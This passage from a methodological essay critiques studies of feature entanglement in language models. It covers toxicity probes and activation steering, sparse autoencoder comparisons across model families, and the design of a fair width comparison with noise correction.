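They then fitted a toxicity probe to every attention head, using 8,960 labelled texts. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. That interval treats the heads as independent, but they all come from the same two models, so it understates the uncertainty. The experiment also measured accuracy, not overlap, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled in OLMo-1B is an inference from the toy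 model.

Steering gives better evidence that toxicity became easier to isolate. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. They scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 and measured the loss on ordinary text to check for side effects.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
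| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it reduced toxicity by 5 points in the clean model and by 33 in the model trained with 4chan data. The two models had the same parameter count and width. With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. A researcher who compared a small model trained on filtered text with a large one trained on less filtered text might see a similar difference and attribute it to size.

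The two models also differed in their total amount of text, because the 4chan posts were added to the clean text. Replacing some of the clean text with 4chan posts would keep the total constant, but the models would then differ in their amount of clean text, which is another confounder.

### Sparse autoencoders add more differences

Toxicity is a concept that researchers chose in advance. To find features without naming them first, many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Comparing the overlap between dictionary directions in small and large models could be misleading. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size and how many directions may be active at once, so neither number measures how many features the model stores. A dictionary can split one feature into several similar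 directions, which would look like entanglement. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, used existing autoencoders for three models from different families.

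| Model | Size | Layer | Dictionary size | Dictionary size ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 5 (last) | 32,768 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 11 (last) | 32,768 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2B | 19 of 26 | 65,536 | 28.4 |

Researchers who compared three models concluded that larger models tend to have more dispersed representations and that noise changes these representations less. Adding noise increased their measure of dispersion about 145-fold in Pythia-70M, by 16% in GPT-2 Small and by 4.5% in Gemma 2 2B. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and these also differ in developer, layer and relative dictionary size, which falls as model size rises.

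The noise result may also reflect differences in the scale of the models' activations. Sun and colleagues added the same absolute amount of noise to all three models. In their data on month names, the average distance between clusters in the autoencoder's output was about 7 for Pythia, 10 for GPT-2 and 359 for Gemma. Gemma's activations are probably much larger, so the same noise would disturb them less. Scaling the noise to each model's typical activation length would test this.

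Pythia-70M was an exception to some of Sun and colleagues' other findings. They suggest that it has the weakest superposition because it is the smallest, citing Liu and colleagues for the idea that superposition becomes more pronounced with scale. But in the language-model results, every size is in the strong superposition regime, and the number of tokens per dimension falls as Pythia grows, from about 98 at 70M to 10 at 12B, so by this count the smallest Pythia is the most crowded. Gemma 2 2B has even more tokens per dimension, about 111, but only because its vocabulary is five times as large. Differences in this count across model families therefore partly reflect the tokenizer.

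Using one family with many autoencoders removes some of these differences. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows:

error ∝ (dictionary size)^(−α)

If α is 0.15, a dictionary four times as large cuts the error by 19%. α varied from layer to layer, so no single scaling law described a whole model. The variation followed the shape of the activations, and in the 9B model a measure of how much the set of activations curves predicted α in held-out layers with an R² of 0.87. A dictionary of straight directions needs many of them to approximate a curve. Neighbouring directions are then similar, even if they all belong to one feature, such as the position of a month in the year.

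Measures of curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets that varied them separately. For most of these datasets, the number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the autoencoder's error fell as its dictionary grew. Curvature mainly determined the error that remained with the largest dictionary. Two language models could therefore differ in autoencoder error because the representations in the chosen layers differ in curvature or dimension, even if their features overlap equally.

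The collection is still a poor basis for comparing 2B with 9B. The only dictionary size available at every layer of both models is about 16,000 directions, which is 7.1 times the width of the 2B model but 4.6 times the width of the 9B. The next size available at every layer is about 65,000 for the 2B and 128,000 for the 9B. Google also trained autoencoders of different sizes for different lengths of time. Zaher and colleagues sensibly fitted each model separately and made no claim about the effect of model size.

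### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare models that differ in width but share their depth, training text and number of tokens, such as Pythia 410M and 1.4B. Several seeds at each width would show how much the overlap varies by chance. Those two models still differ in learning rate, so new training runs that follow μP's learning-rate rules would be better.

The features should also be the same. That means choosing named concepts in advance and using the same prompts, token position and probe in every model. Even then, estimation error can produce a false trend. Suppose the directions for anger and fear have a true cosine of 0.6 at every width. Each concept shifts the activations by two standard deviations, all other directions contain only noise, and the researcher estimates each direction from its own 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The noise adds length to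 both estimated directions but, on average, no overlap. The measured cosine is about

0.6 × 4 / (4 + 0.01m)

This gives 0.26 at width 512 and 0.04 at width 5,120. Real activations are less noisy, so the drop would be smaller, but it would look exactly like disentanglement. The same effect would also narrow the spread of similarities between concepts, which could partly explain Jeong's finding that similarities between emotion directions vary less in larger models.

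A researcher can correct for this by estimating each direction twice from separate examples. Without noise, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction would be 1. In this example it is 0.44 at width 512 and 0.07 at width 5,120, and dividing the measured cosine between the concepts by these values recovers 0.6 at both widths. If the two concepts differ in this cosine, the divisor is the square root of the product of their two values. At width 5,120 the divisor is so small that the corrected value would be very imprecise, so wide models need more examples.

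The autoencoders for every model should have the same design, number of active directions and amount of training, and the activation vectors should have a comparable scale. Because the models differ in width, the autoencoders can't have both the same dictionary size and the same ratio of dictionary size to width, so the researcher should report results for both choices. Comparing all layers, or layers with similar curvature and dimension, would reduce the differences that Zaher and colleagues found. Each width also needs its own null baseline, for example from directions fitted to shuffled labels.

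An experiment should measure the outcome its claim is about. To test whether features become easier to isolate as models get wider, a researcher could steer one concept by the same measured amount in each model and record how much other concepts change. If these side effects shrink with width by more than the baseline predicts, in several matched pairs and across seeds, that would be good evidence that wider models separate those features better.
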